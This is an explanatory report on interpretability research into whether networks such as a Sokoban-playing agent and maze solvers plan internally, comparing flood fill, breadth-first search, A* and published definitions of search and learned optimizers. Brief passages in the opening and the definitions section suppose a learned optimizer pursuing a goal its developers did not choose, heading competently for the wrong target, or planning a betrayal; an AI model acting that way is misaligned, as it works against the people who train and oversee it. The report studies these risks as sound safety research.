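# How neural networks build plans step by step, and when this counts as search

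## Networks that compute in steps, and the puzzles used to study them

Some trained neural networks gradually work out several future actions before taking the first one. In one agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, the planned route for a box grows longer from one internal update to the next. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, parts of a route can appear at successive stages of a single pass through the network. Researchers can read these partial routes from the numbers inside the network, but they disagree about whether the process counts as search.

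Suppose a network is given a straight corridor with the start at one end and the exit at the other, and at each update it marks one more square until the marks reach the exit. A planner that builds a route one step at a time would leave this trail, but so would a process that spreads like paint, marking every square next to a marked one without comparing routes. The two differ at a fork, where the spreading process marks both arms, whereas a planner may favour one arm and later abandon it. Much of the debate is therefore about forks, and whether a path that appears and then disappears is enough to show that the network was planning.

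Safety researchers care whether a network searches because one that searches internally for ways to meet a goal (a learned optimizer) may pursue a goal its developers did not choose, in ways nobody foresaw. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies the internals of a Sokoban agent for a similar reason, because people cannot easily foresee the consequences when an agent reaches its goal through a long and unexpected sequence of actions.

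### Layers, ticks and hidden states

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input, such as an image of a game board, is a list of numbers. Each stage of the chain, called a layer, multiplies the numbers by weights, sums the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The layers run in a fixed order. Training sets the weights through many small corrections, and then they stay fixed. The hidden state is the set of numbers that the network carries from one stage to the next.

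Networks for board games and mazes usually keep the hidden state in the shape of the board, with a few dozen numbers for each square. Their layers are mostly convolutions, which update every square by the same rule from the numbers at that square and its immediate neighbours. With the usual 3×3 filter, information travels one square per layer, so a wall eight squares away cannot affect a given square until eight layers have run, unless the network has a way to broadcast a summary of the whole board. Without one, anything that depends on distant squares must build up outward step by step, whatever method the network uses. A path that grows one square at a time is therefore weak evidence of planning on its own.

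Transformers split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a hidden state for each token's position, rather than for positions on a grid. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions at any distance, and a small network that works on each position separately. The number of layers still limits how many operations can follow one another in a single pass.

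A recurrent network gets more steps from the same weights by running its layers repeatedly on its own hidden state. Each of these updates is called a tick, and the network may run several ticks before it acts. The Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has three layers and runs three ticks per move, so it goes through nine stages of computation before each move.

At least on some tasks, repeating a layer works nearly as well as adding a new one. In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) compared recurrent networks with ordinary ones of the same effective depth, the number of layers from input to output, counting repeats. A network with four ordinary layers and one layer that runs three times has an effective depth of seven. On a standard set of small photographs, a recurrent network of effective depth 15 with 12 million weights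 classified images almost exactly as well as a 15-layer network with 31 million. In a variant with widened filters, both kinds of network solved about 75% of small mazes at depth 8 and about 95% at depth 20.

Receptive field size explains part of that gain, since a shallow network cannot connect the two ends of a board. But eight 3×3 convolutions already cover a small maze from edge to edge, and accuracy kept rising past depth 20, so the extra steps must do something besides connecting distant squares. The result fits planning, but it fits equally well with a network that spreads a mark through the maze one square per step, which would also need many steps because a winding corridor is much longer than the board is wide.

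### Refining an answer in stages

The idea that a network improves one answer over many layers, instead of computing something new at each, goes back to work on image classifiers. Residual networks, a design from the mid-2010s, have layers that add a correction to the hidden state and leave the rest of it in place. If $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$ and $F_l$ is what that layer computes, then

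$$h_l = h_{l-1} + F_l(h_{l-1}).$$

Transformers have the same structure, so the final state is the encoded input plus the sum of every layer's contribution (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). An early layer's contribution persists until a later layer adds something that cancels it, so removing a partial answer takes additional computation.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, worked out what this design does to the loss, the number that measures how wrong the output is and that training drives down. When each correction is small, the loss at the end is approximately

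$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}.$$

The gradient, the last factor in the sum, points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Training lowers the sum, which encourages each $F_j$ to point the opposite way. Each layer then takes something like one gradient descent step, and the stack of layers resembles a procedure that repeatedly refines an estimate.

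Their measurements supported this for the network's later blocks, which made small corrections that pointed against the gradient. When the researchers attached the final classifier after successive blocks, accuracy rose gradually from one to the next. In two of the four networks, however, the first few blocks changed the hidden state by up to twice its own size, and accuracy collapsed when the researchers removed them. The researchers also ran the last block of one network for 20 more steps than in training, with its output scaled down. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53% on test images close to the border between two classes, but there were only about 51 such images, so the gain was roughly five images. The loss on the whole test set went up.

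*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) applied the same measurement to transformers and found that the correction pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time at every layer.

There is good evidence that many networks refine their answers, but refining an answer is a more modest achievement than assembling one from parts, and it does not show that a network plans. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examined the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families of language models, mostly on a handful of arithmetic word problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely changed what later layers computed or the predictions for later words. The layers in the second half mainly adjusted the probabilities of the next word. The paper also found no evidence that questions with more reasoning steps used more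 layers. Building a plan in stages requires later stages to use the results of earlier ones, which was missing here.

### Probes, intermediate readouts and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's hidden state without changing the network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier, to name the object in the picture. The probe on the raw image was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell to 76% after the seventh block and 31% after the sixteenth and last.

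A probe's good score shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this gap as a main limitation of the method and cites work in which probes recovered a property that was of no use for the network's own task. A powerful probe may also do the computation itself or memorise its training examples. One control is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its score from the first probe's. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used another control when they probed a Sokoban agent for its future moves. The probe on the agent's hidden state did far better than one given only the picture of the board.

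An intermediate readout needs little or no new training. The researcher passes an unfinished hidden state through the network's own output stage, as if the computation had ended there. In a recurrent maze solver, this shows the path the network would draw if it stopped after a given iteration. For language models, the standard version is the logit lens, which rescales the hidden state after some layer and converts it into scores for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens can mislead because middle layers may encode information differently from the last layer. In the language model BLOOM 560M, for example, it gives very high probability to the word the model has just received. The tuned lens corrects for these differences by applying a small linear map, fitted separately for each layer, before the conversion.

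Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four language models. In one of them, Pythia 6.9B, the top candidate after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the final prediction. Across the models, later layers replaced about 60 to 80% of the early top candidates. A common token is the best guess when a layer has received almost none of the context, so most of these replacements look like an estimate improving as information arrives. They give little evidence that the network tried an option and dropped it.

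Interventions go further, because they change a hidden state or a weight and record the effect on behaviour. Gupta and colleagues copied a hidden state from a run in which Pythia judged whether a text was positive or negative into a run in which it answered a multiple-choice question. When they made the swap in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but when they made it in a late layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative".

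An ablation is an intervention that deletes something. Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the 96 channels of their Sokoban agent's hidden state (a channel holds one number for each square) into 59 that seemed to store the plan and 37 that did not. They then wiped what each group had carried over from earlier moves. Wiping the 59 lowered the rate at which the agent solved levels by 57.6%, and wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also wiped a random 37 of the 59, which lowered the rate by 41.3%. A small drop after an ablation does not prove that the deleted part was unused, because later layers can make up for it. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) discusses this effect, called self-repair.

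### The puzzles

Sokoban is played on a small grid with walls. In the version that Bush and colleagues used, the grid is 8×8 and the player must move four boxes onto four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box one square by stepping into it, provided the square behind the box is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner away from any target is stuck and the level is lost. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all such problems. An agent benefits greatly from planning its route before it pushes a box.

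Mazes are simpler. A common program for generating them starts with walls around every cell and moves at random from cell to unvisited neighbour, removing the wall between them each time. At a dead end, it goes back to the last cell that still has an unvisited neighbour. The finished maze has exactly one route between any two cells. Schwarzschild and colleagues generated their mazes this way and gave them to networks as coloured images. A network had to label every pixel as on or off the route, and a single wrong pixel made the whole answer wrong.

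A maze without loops can be solved without making any choices, by repeatedly walling up every dead end except the start and the exit until only the route remains open. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, also tested mazes with loops, made by opening extra passages. This rule doesn't remove loops, so a solver has to choose between routes to find a shortest one. Two networks that solved every small loop-free maze lost accuracy quickly once loops were added. Success on loop-free mazes alone therefore doesn't show whether a network compares alternatives.

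A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. A maze is a graph whose nodes are cells, but a graph doesn't need a grid. In the graph reachability task, the network must say whether a chain of links leads from one given node to another. Researchers who work with transformers often list the links in scrambled order, so two connected nodes may be far apart in the input and the network has to find out which links join up. The network can answer yes or no by spreading a mark from the first node along the links until no new nodes are marked. To give the route, it must also keep track of how the mark reached the second node.

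In Sudoku, the solver fills a 9×9 grid so that each row, column and 3×3 block contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. Simple elimination is enough to solve easy puzzles, because each placed digit rules out the same digit elsewhere in its row, column and block, and the remaining squares can be filled one after another. On harder puzzles simple elimination stalls, and many solvers then try a digit, follow its consequences, and erase it if any digit ends up twice in one row, column or block.

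## Flood fill, search and what separates them

The contrast between eliminating digits and guessing them also appears in mazes, where there is less to keep track of because only the free cells and the connections between them matter.

### Flood fill on a small maze

Flood fill begins with a mark on one cell. At each tick, every free cell directly above, below, left or right of a marked cell receives a mark too, and the process ends at the first tick that changes nothing. Let $m_t(x)$ be 1 if cell $x$ has a mark after $t$ ticks and 0 if it doesn't, and let $N(x)$ be the free cells next to $x$. For every free cell,

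$$m_{t+1}(x) = \max\Big(m_t(x),\ \max_{y \in N(x)} m_t(y)\Big).$$

The tick at which a cell first gets its mark equals its distance from the starting cell, which is the number of steps on the shortest route. A cell $t+1$ steps away always has a neighbour $t$ steps away, so it gets its mark one tick after that neighbour does. To record the distances, the procedure writes the tick number into each cell instead of a plain mark.

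In the maze below, the start is the top left cell and the exit the bottom right. Hash signs are walls, and dots are unlabeled free cells.

```
tick 0         tick 1         tick 2
0 . . . .      0 1 . . .      0 1 2 . .
. # # # .      1 # # # .      1 # # # .
. . . # .      . . . # .      2 . . # .
# # . # .      # # . # .      # # . # .
. . . # .      . . . # .      . . . # .
```

tick 3         tick 4         tick 5
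0 1 2 3 .      0 1 2 3 4      0 1 2 3 4
1 # # # .      1 # # # .      1 # # # 5
2 3 . # .      2 3 4 # .      2 3 4 # .
# # . # .      # # . # .      # # 5 # .
. . . # .      . . . # .      . . . # .

tick 6         tick 7         tick 8
0 1 2 3 4      0 1 2 3 4      0 1 2 3 4
1 # # # 5      1 # # # 5      1 # # # 5
2 3 4 # 6      2 3 4 # 6      2 3 4 # 6
# # 5 # .      # # 5 # 7      # # 5 # 7
. . 6 # .      . 7 6 # .      8 7 6 # 8
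```

A ninth tick changes nothing. Two corridors leave the start. One runs along the top and down the right side to the exit, and the other winds through the middle to a dead end in the bottom left corner. Flood fill extends both at the same rate and labels the last cell of the dead end on the same tick as the exit.

These labels are distances, so getting a route from them takes another operation. One option is to walk back from the exit, always to a neighbour whose label is lower by one, which traces the top corridor in reverse. Another is to run a second flood from the exit, add the two labels in each cell and keep the cells where the sum is 8. This keeps every cell of the top corridor and removes the first cell of the lower corridor, where the sum is 1 + 9 = 10. A route can therefore appear in a network that has only spread and added numbers.

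Removing the wall in the bottom row, fourth column, gives the lower corridor its own route to the exit, also eight steps long. The exit then has two neighbours labelled 7, and the sum rule keeps both routes. An agent has to walk one of them, but flood fill has no rule for choosing between them.

### Breadth-first search on the same maze

Introductory courses on search algorithms usually start with breadth-first search. It keeps a queue of cells, which at first holds only the start cell, labelled 0. The algorithm repeatedly removes the cell at the front, gives each of that cell's unlabelled free neighbours a label one higher than its own, and adds those neighbours to the back. It stops when the queue is empty.

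Write (2,1) for the cell in row 2, column 1. On the original maze, if the algorithm handles the neighbour to the right before the one below, it goes through the cells in this order:

| Cells taken from the queue, in order | Cells labelled, now waiting in the queue | Their label |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (1,2), (2,1) | 1 |
| (1,2), (2,1) | (1,3), (3,1) | 2 |
| (1,3), (3,1) | (1,4), (3,2) | 3 |
| (1,4), (3,2) | (1,5), (3,3) | 4 |
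| (1,5), (3,3) | (2,5), (4,3) | 5 |
| (2,5), (4,3) | (3,5), (5,3) | 6 |
| (3,5), (5,3) | (4,5), (5,2) | 7 |
| (4,5), (5,2) | (5,5), (5,1) | 8 |
| (5,5), (5,1) | none | |

Breadth-first search gives all 17 free cells the same labels as flood fill. It processes each cell once, while flood fill recomputes all 17 on each of nine ticks, for 153 updates. A convolutional network gains nothing from fewer updates, since its layers update every square on every pass anyway.

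Flood fill and breadth-first search compute the same distances for every maze, so if "search" describes what a procedure computes, flood fill is search whenever breadth-first search is. If the word describes how a procedure works, one may count as search and the other may not, because breadth-first search keeps an explicit list of places left to explore and takes them one at a time, while flood fill processes every cell at once without a list.

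Visiting nearer cells before farther ones keeps the distances correct. The order within a single distance doesn't matter, because the queue holds only the outer edge of the flood and swapping two cells at the same distance leaves the labels unchanged. In the maze with the missing wall, a procedure that followed the lower corridor to the exit and then continued backwards up the other one would label (1,2) with 15, although that cell is right next to the start. A procedure can avoid this error by advancing evenly, as flood fill and breadth-first search do, or by lowering a label when it finds a shorter path.

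### Value iteration

Value iteration is a method from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. It estimates how good each state is, meaning how much total reward an agent can still collect from there. Let $s_a$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, $r(s,a)$ the reward for that step, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. When each action has one certain outcome, the update is

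$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, V_k(s_a) \,\big].$$

When outcomes are uncertain, the bracket becomes an average over the possible outcomes. The method updates all states at once and repeats this until the values settle.

In the maze, each step gives a reward of −1, and $\gamma = 1$. The exit has a fixed value of 0, and every other cell starts at minus infinity, meaning "no known way out". After $k$ iterations, the value of each cell within $k$ steps of the exit is minus its distance from the exit. So on this problem value iteration is flood fill from the exit with the signs reversed, and the start gets its value of −8 at the eighth iteration. The agent then moves to whichever neighbour has the highest value.

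A small change to the example makes the best first move switch partway through the computation, which looks like a change of mind. Suppose (3,1), two steps below the start, is a second exit with a penalty of 10 for using it. After two iterations the start has the value −12, and its best first move is down. That stays true until the eighth iteration, when the value from the exit without a penalty reaches the start. The start's value then rises to −8, and the best first move becomes right. The method used the same update rule throughout and never put one route ahead of the other to find out where it led. It only adjusted an estimate, replacing the best total known so far with a better one. Revision, in the sense used from here on, requires a commitment that can be withdrawn. Whether revision is what separates search from propagation is a separate question.

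### Constraint propagation and backtracking

A constraint problem has variables, a list of possible values for each variable, and rules about which values can go together. In Sudoku, the squares are the variables. Constraint propagation deletes a value from one variable's list when a rule makes it incompatible with every value left in another variable's list. Each deletion may trigger more, and the process stops when no more values can be deleted. Simple elimination in Sudoku works this way, and so does filling in the dead ends of a maze.

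Propagation can stall before the problem is solved. For example, three squares in the same row, A, B and C, must all hold different numbers. A can be 1, 2 or 3, while B and C can each be 1 or 2. B and C must use up 1 and 2, so A has to be 3. But propagation that checks one pair of squares at a time deletes nothing, because each value in a square is compatible with some value in each of the others. If A is 1, B can be 2 and C can be 2, and checking A against each of them separately misses that they can't both be 2.

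Depth-first search with backtracking solves the puzzle by guessing. It sets A to 1, which forces B and C both to be 2 and breaks the rule. It withdraws the guess and tries 2, which fails in the same way, then tries 3, which leaves B and C free to be 1 and 2. A stronger propagation rule, applied to all three squares together, would have found the answer without a guess, since two squares that share the same two candidates must use both. So a puzzle that requires guessing under one propagation rule may not require it under a stronger one.

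In the original maze, depth-first search follows one corridor as far as it goes. If it tries down before right, it walks eight steps into the dead end at (5,1), backs up one cell at a time to the start, the last cell with an untried neighbour, and then walks eight steps to the exit. If it tries right before down, it reaches the exit without entering the lower corridor. The number of cells it visits depends on the order in which it tries directions, whereas flood fill labels the same 17 cells in any order.

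The constraint literature treats search and propagation as different techniques. The *Handbook of Constraint Programming* describes backtracking, a form of search, as a depth-first walk through a tree of alternative choices, which the algorithm builds as it goes. Propagation removes local inconsistencies, and Alan Mackworth set it out in 1977 as something to do before trying to build a full solution. In 1989, Nadel compared algorithms for constraint problems and sorted them into tree search, arc consistency (the pairwise deletion that stalled on A, B and C) and hybrids of the two. A hybrid might guess one value, propagate the consequences, and guess again only where propagation stalls. A network could do the same, so finding propagation inside it doesn't rule out search, and we need evidence about whether it also makes guesses.

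### Control with and without a way back

Nils Nilsson's 1980 textbook *Principles of Artificial Intelligence* distinguished irrevocable from tentative control, terms that apply to both mazes and constraint problems. The course notes *AI Production Systems* define them for a production system, which has a database that describes the current situation, rules that can change the database, and a control strategy that selects the next rule to apply. Under irrevocable control, the system applies a rule with no provision for reconsidering it. Under tentative control, it keeps the means to return to that point and apply a different rule. Backtracking and graph search use tentative control. Hill climbing, which always takes the step that looks best from the current state, uses irrevocable control.

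Hill climbing can fail on the maze when each cell's score is the number of steps it would take to reach the exit without walls. Both neighbours of the start score 7. If hill climbing moves to the one below, the score improves at every step until it reaches (5,3), two cells from the exit with a wall in between. The only unvisited cell it can move to from there has a worse score, so it stops. According to the lecture slides *Search Strategies* (2019), best-first search keeps every open node (a state it could still explore) and selects the one that seems best, while hill climbing discards the nodes it doesn't select.

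Flood fill is irrevocable too, but it never gets stuck. *Commutative Production Systems*, from the same course, explains why. In a commutative system, applying one rule never blocks another, a satisfied goal stays satisfied, and the order of the rules doesn't affect the result. No rule application ever needs undoing, so irrevocable control is always enough. Plain flood fill meets all three conditions. A mark in one corridor never prevents a mark in the other, a marked exit stays marked, and any order of marking fills the same cells. Guessing in Sudoku doesn't meet the conditions, because a 1 in square A rules out a 1 in square B.

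Irrevocable control includes methods that pick one branch and can't recover from a bad choice, as well as methods that never pick a branch. A method with tentative control picks a branch but can recover if the choice was bad.

A* shows what tentative control adds. It gives each open cell the score

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance already travelled and $h(n)$ an estimate of the distance left, here the number of steps without walls. It always expands the open cell with the lowest score, which means that it labels that cell's neighbours and adds them to the open list. In the maze, all the cells from the start to (5,3) score 8, and so does the whole top corridor. Suppose A* breaks ties in favour of the lower corridor. It runs down to (5,3), where the next cell, (5,2), scores 7 + 3 = 10. A* leaves that cell on the list, goes back to (1,2), which still scores 8, and follows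 the top corridor to the exit. It never labels the dead end at (5,1). Depth-first search had to hit the wall before it turned back, but A* dropped the corridor as soon as another looked better.

### Published definitions of search, planning and learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or other candidates for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training algorithms, which search through possible weights, and planning algorithms both qualify. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no algorithm, so the optimizer is the person who designed it.

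The paper calls a learned optimizer a "mesa-optimizer" and gives an example of how its learned goal could be wrong. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its goal may be to reach doors or to reach red things, and the difference shows only when the doors are blue.

This definition concerns the algorithm inside a system, so behaviour alone can't show whether the system searches. A 5×5 maze with a fixed start and exit has 23 other cells, each either wall or free, which gives about 8.4 million possible mazes. A computer could store the best route for each one. The lookup table would then give routes as good as those A* finds, without searching, because the search happened when somebody filled in the table. At 10×10 there are about $3 \times 10^{29}$ mazes, so a network that reliably solves new ones can't have memorised them all. It must compute the routes, though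 it could do that with flood fill instead of search.

Hubinger and colleagues' underlying worry is a system that pushes towards a coherent but unsafe objective, but they write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

In *Selection vs Control*, a response to the paper, Abram Demski objects that the definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. A selection process can try any option, gets feedback on how good it is, and is judged only by its final choice. Simulated annealing, which repeatedly proposes a solution and scores it, is an example. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one run in which every decision counts. The missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and still steer by fixed formulas, without comparing plans. A chess program is a controller in the game, since it can't take a move back, but it selects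 each move from many possible ones.

Demski doubts that the line between selection and control is sharp. A good selection process must decide which option to evaluate next, and since each evaluation takes time, that decision is a control problem. He tries defining the two by the quality of their feedback, then by whether earlier choices affect later ones, then by whether only the end result matters, and finds cases that don't fit. He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system.

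Bush and colleagues loosen the usual definition of planning in reinforcement learning, which is using an explicit model of the environment to select actions by their predicted long-term consequences. Their Sokoban agent has no explicit model by design, so that definition would have excluded it in advance. They instead require that an agent form plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluate them by predicting their consequences in any way, and be influenced by them when it acts. They accept signs that the agent avoids or improves bad plans as evidence of evaluation.

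According to Taufeeque and colleagues, a search algorithm needs a representation of states, a transition model that determines which states can follow from which, a heuristic that determines which states to expand, and a value function that selects the final plan. A* uses the score $f$ as its heuristic and selects the final plan by actual path length. The chess engine Stockfish uses move ordering and rules for skipping unpromising moves to decide what to expand, and recent versions evaluate the resulting positions with a learned function. Taufeeque and colleagues match parts of their Sokoban agent to this list and conclude that it is a learned optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. They claim to have found only some components of a transition model, so their conclusion depends on how complete a part must be to count.

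The table applies each definition to four maze solvers, assuming in every case that an agent then walks the route. Flood fill here means the version with distance labels.

| Definition | Flood fill | A* | Depth-first search | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | Doubtful: labels cells but never scores one candidate route against another | Yes: seeks the shortest route | Yes, if reaching the exit counts as an objective | No |
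| Selection (*Selection vs Control*) | Doubtful: covers every cell but rates none | Yes | Yes, with pass or fail as the only feedback | No |
| Planning (Bush and colleagues) | Forms and follows a route; evaluates only if a distance label counts as a predicted consequence | Yes | Yes, but checks only whether a route gets through | No: retrieves a route without evaluating it |
| Four components (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Has states, transitions and a way to select a route, but expands everything | All four | All four, if a fixed order of trying counts as a heuristic | States only |

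All four definitions include A* and exclude the lookup table. Depth-first search also qualifies if they are read generously. They give no clear answer on flood fill, and value iteration makes the difficulty worse. Value iteration has an explicit reward and compares actions at every step, and most textbooks call it a planning algorithm, so it has a good claim to be an optimizer. Yet on the maze it is the same as flood fill from the exit. The same numbers change in the same order, so whether the process looks like an optimizer depends on how it is described.

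### The broad and narrow senses of search

From here on, this report distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of "search". In the broad sense, search is any procedure that explores a space of states to find one that meets a goal. This includes flood fill, breadth-first search, value iteration, hill climbing, depth-first search and A*. In the narrow sense, search provisionally puts some alternatives ahead of others and can return to the rest. Depth-first search and A* do this. Hill climbing doesn't qualify because it can't return, and flood fill doesn't because it never puts one corridor ahead of another. Constraint propagation doesn't qualify either, until the solver starts guessing.

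This report counts breadth-first search as search only in the broad sense. It explores cells in order of distance from the start, without predicting which branch will succeed, so no corridor gets more than one step ahead of the others. It does return to cells it left waiting, so a literal reading of the narrow sense could include it.

The broad sense of "search" matches ordinary usage. The lecture slides *Searching* say that we search when we can specify a solution but have no algorithm for finding one, and a definition that excluded breadth-first search would surprise anyone who has taught the subject. The broad sense may also suit the safety question better. An agent that flood-fills can reach the exit of a maze it has never seen, wherever the exit is, and if it has learned to head for the wrong thing, it will get there just as competently. Demski makes the related point that controllers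 might be badly misaligned without any search inside, though they would be less likely to plan a betrayal in advance.

Calling a network's method "search" in the broad sense explains little about how the network works. Almost any network that solves unfamiliar mazes would qualify, and we still wouldn't know whether its method could handle a harder problem.

The narrow sense of search is more useful when there are too many states to mark, because flood fill has to store a mark for every state. This is easy in a maze, where the states are the cells. But an 8×8 Sokoban board without inner walls has about 38 million arrangements of four boxes and a player. The hidden state that Bush and colleagues probed has 6,144 numbers (64 squares × 32 channels × 3 layers), far too few to mark every arrangement separately. A network of that size could still flood the board for one box at a time, ignoring how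 the boxes block one another. To take the blocking into account, it would have to explore some arrangements and postpone or skip others, as search in the narrow sense does.

The narrow sense is harder to apply, however. A network with graded activations may slightly favour one branch while it develops both, so being "ahead" becomes a matter of degree. An algorithm may also never use its ability to return. If A* breaks its ties towards the top corridor, it reaches the exit without going back, and its path on that maze grows exactly as it would under hill climbing that also started to the right. The two algorithms behave differently only on a maze where the first choice is wrong.

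## When an intermediate state is a partial plan

To tell whether a network reversed a choice, researchers must first find that choice in its hidden state. Much of what they can read there affects behaviour but isn't a plan. In the maze, for example, the distance labels after four ticks of flood fill cover both corridors equally. An agent may use these labels later, but they don't yet represent any move it will make.

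An intermediate state is a partial plan if it meets three conditions. First, it predicts the agent's future actions better than the input alone does. Second, the predicted actions form a sequence the agent could carry out. Third, changing the state changes the agent's behaviour as the interpretation of the state predicts. For example, if a researcher rewrites "this box goes right" as "this box goes down", the box goes down. A state can meet one condition and fail another, so each needs its own experiment.

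### Reading future moves square by square

Bush and colleagues had to guess what form a plan would take before they could look for one. Their agent's hidden state has 32 numbers per layer for every square of the board, so they looked for plans laid out square by square. They defined two labels for each square. *Agent Approach Direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and *Box Push Direction* is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either label can also be "never". Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode ended.

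Their smallest probe, called 1×1, receives the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and has 160 weights. They trained it on 3,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 others. For most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would look accurate. The researchers therefore computed an F1 score for each of the five possible answers,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For the answer "up", $P$ is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, and $R$ is the share of true "up" squares that it finds. The macro F1 is the plain average over the five answers, so "never" counts for only a fifth of it. Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues report for each answer gives these values:

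| What the probe receives | Agent Approach Direction | Box Push Direction |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the hidden state (layers 1, 2, 3) | 0.80, 0.86, 0.85 | 0.87, 0.93, 0.87 |
| A 3×3 patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| A 3×3 patch of the hidden state (layers 1, 2, 3) | 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.95, 0.94 |

Giving the probes a wider view doubles the score of the board-only probe but adds much less to the score of the hidden-state probe. The network therefore stores most of what it has computed about a square's future at that square.

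The baseline comparison with the board shows only that a simple weighted sum over nearby squares can't recover the agent's moves. The boards the agent has seen do determine those moves, because Sokoban has no chance in it and the trained agent always takes its highest-scoring move. Anyone who could run the agent's computation could therefore predict every move from the input. A probe with 160 weights couldn't have done that computation on its own, so the network must have done most of it before the probe read the result.

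### From arrows to a route

When the probe's direction labels are drawn as arrows on their squares, the arrows mostly form paths from a box to a target. A 1×1 probe reads each square separately, so it cannot make neighbouring arrows agree. But the true labels always form connected paths, so any accurate probe will draw mostly connected ones. In layer 2, the box probe finds about 92% of the true arrows in each direction. If its misses were independent, it would draw a route of eight pushes without a gap about half the time.

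Bush and colleagues don't report how many routes were complete. They chose many of their examples from positions where the plan was right in at least one layer, and even those examples contain mistakes. Most of the mistakes are in the agent's walks between pushes, and nearly all disappear as the episode goes on. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) roughly measured how complete the routes were in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* by adding up the lengths of the unbroken chains of arrows that start at boxes. The chains got longer when the agent had extra ticks before its first move.

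The order of pushes along a single route follows from the geometry, but the arrows don't show which of four boxes the agent will move first. Bush and colleagues tested whether the network also stores its plan as a list of upcoming moves. They trained probes on a whole layer of the hidden state, which took 10,240 weights, to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead. These probes did only somewhat better than probes trained on the board. The plan is closer to a map with routes drawn on it than to a list of instructions, and something else in the network must determine which route the agent follows next. Taufeeque and colleagues, who later analyzed a similar agent weight by weight, say they can't explain how it switches between boxes.

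### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the agent uses the arrows, Bush and colleagues wrote new ones into its hidden state. A probe scores answer $k$ for a square by multiplying the square's numbers $g$ by a list of weights $w_k$ and adding up the products. Adding those weights to the hidden state,

$$g' = g + w_k,$$

raises the score of answer $k$. If the network uses the same direction in its hidden state that the probe does, it should now act as if $k$ were part of its plan.

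They built two sets of 200 levels, each by rotating and reflecting 25 hand-made levels. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. In the Box-Shortcut levels, it can push one box to its target by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short option. At every step, they added the weights for "never" to every square of the short option. They also added the weights for the correct direction to the first square of the long option until the agent had used that square. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long option. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

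| Edited layer | Agent-Shortcut, probe weights | Agent-Shortcut, random weights | Box-Shortcut, probe weights | Box-Shortcut, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random edits often work too, so a disturbance of this size can push the agent off the short option whatever the edit contains. The results also varied widely between sets of random weights, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points in the Agent-Shortcut levels. The clearest evidence for a box plan comes from layer 3, where edits using the probe's weights succeeded in 80.6% of levels and edits using random weights succeeded in 4.1%. The gap is much smaller in layer 1.

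Some of this success may have a simpler explanation: writing "never" on every square of the short path may act like a wall, so that the agent takes the long path only because the short one looks closed. Bush and colleagues checked this by leaving out the "never" edits. Success rates fell in both kinds of level, but much further in the Agent-Shortcut levels. The agent's own walks seem to depend heavily on avoiding squares marked "never", while its box routes respond more to the arrow at the start of the new route. In the examples the researchers show, the probe then finds that the network has extended the long route well beyond the square where they wrote an arrow.

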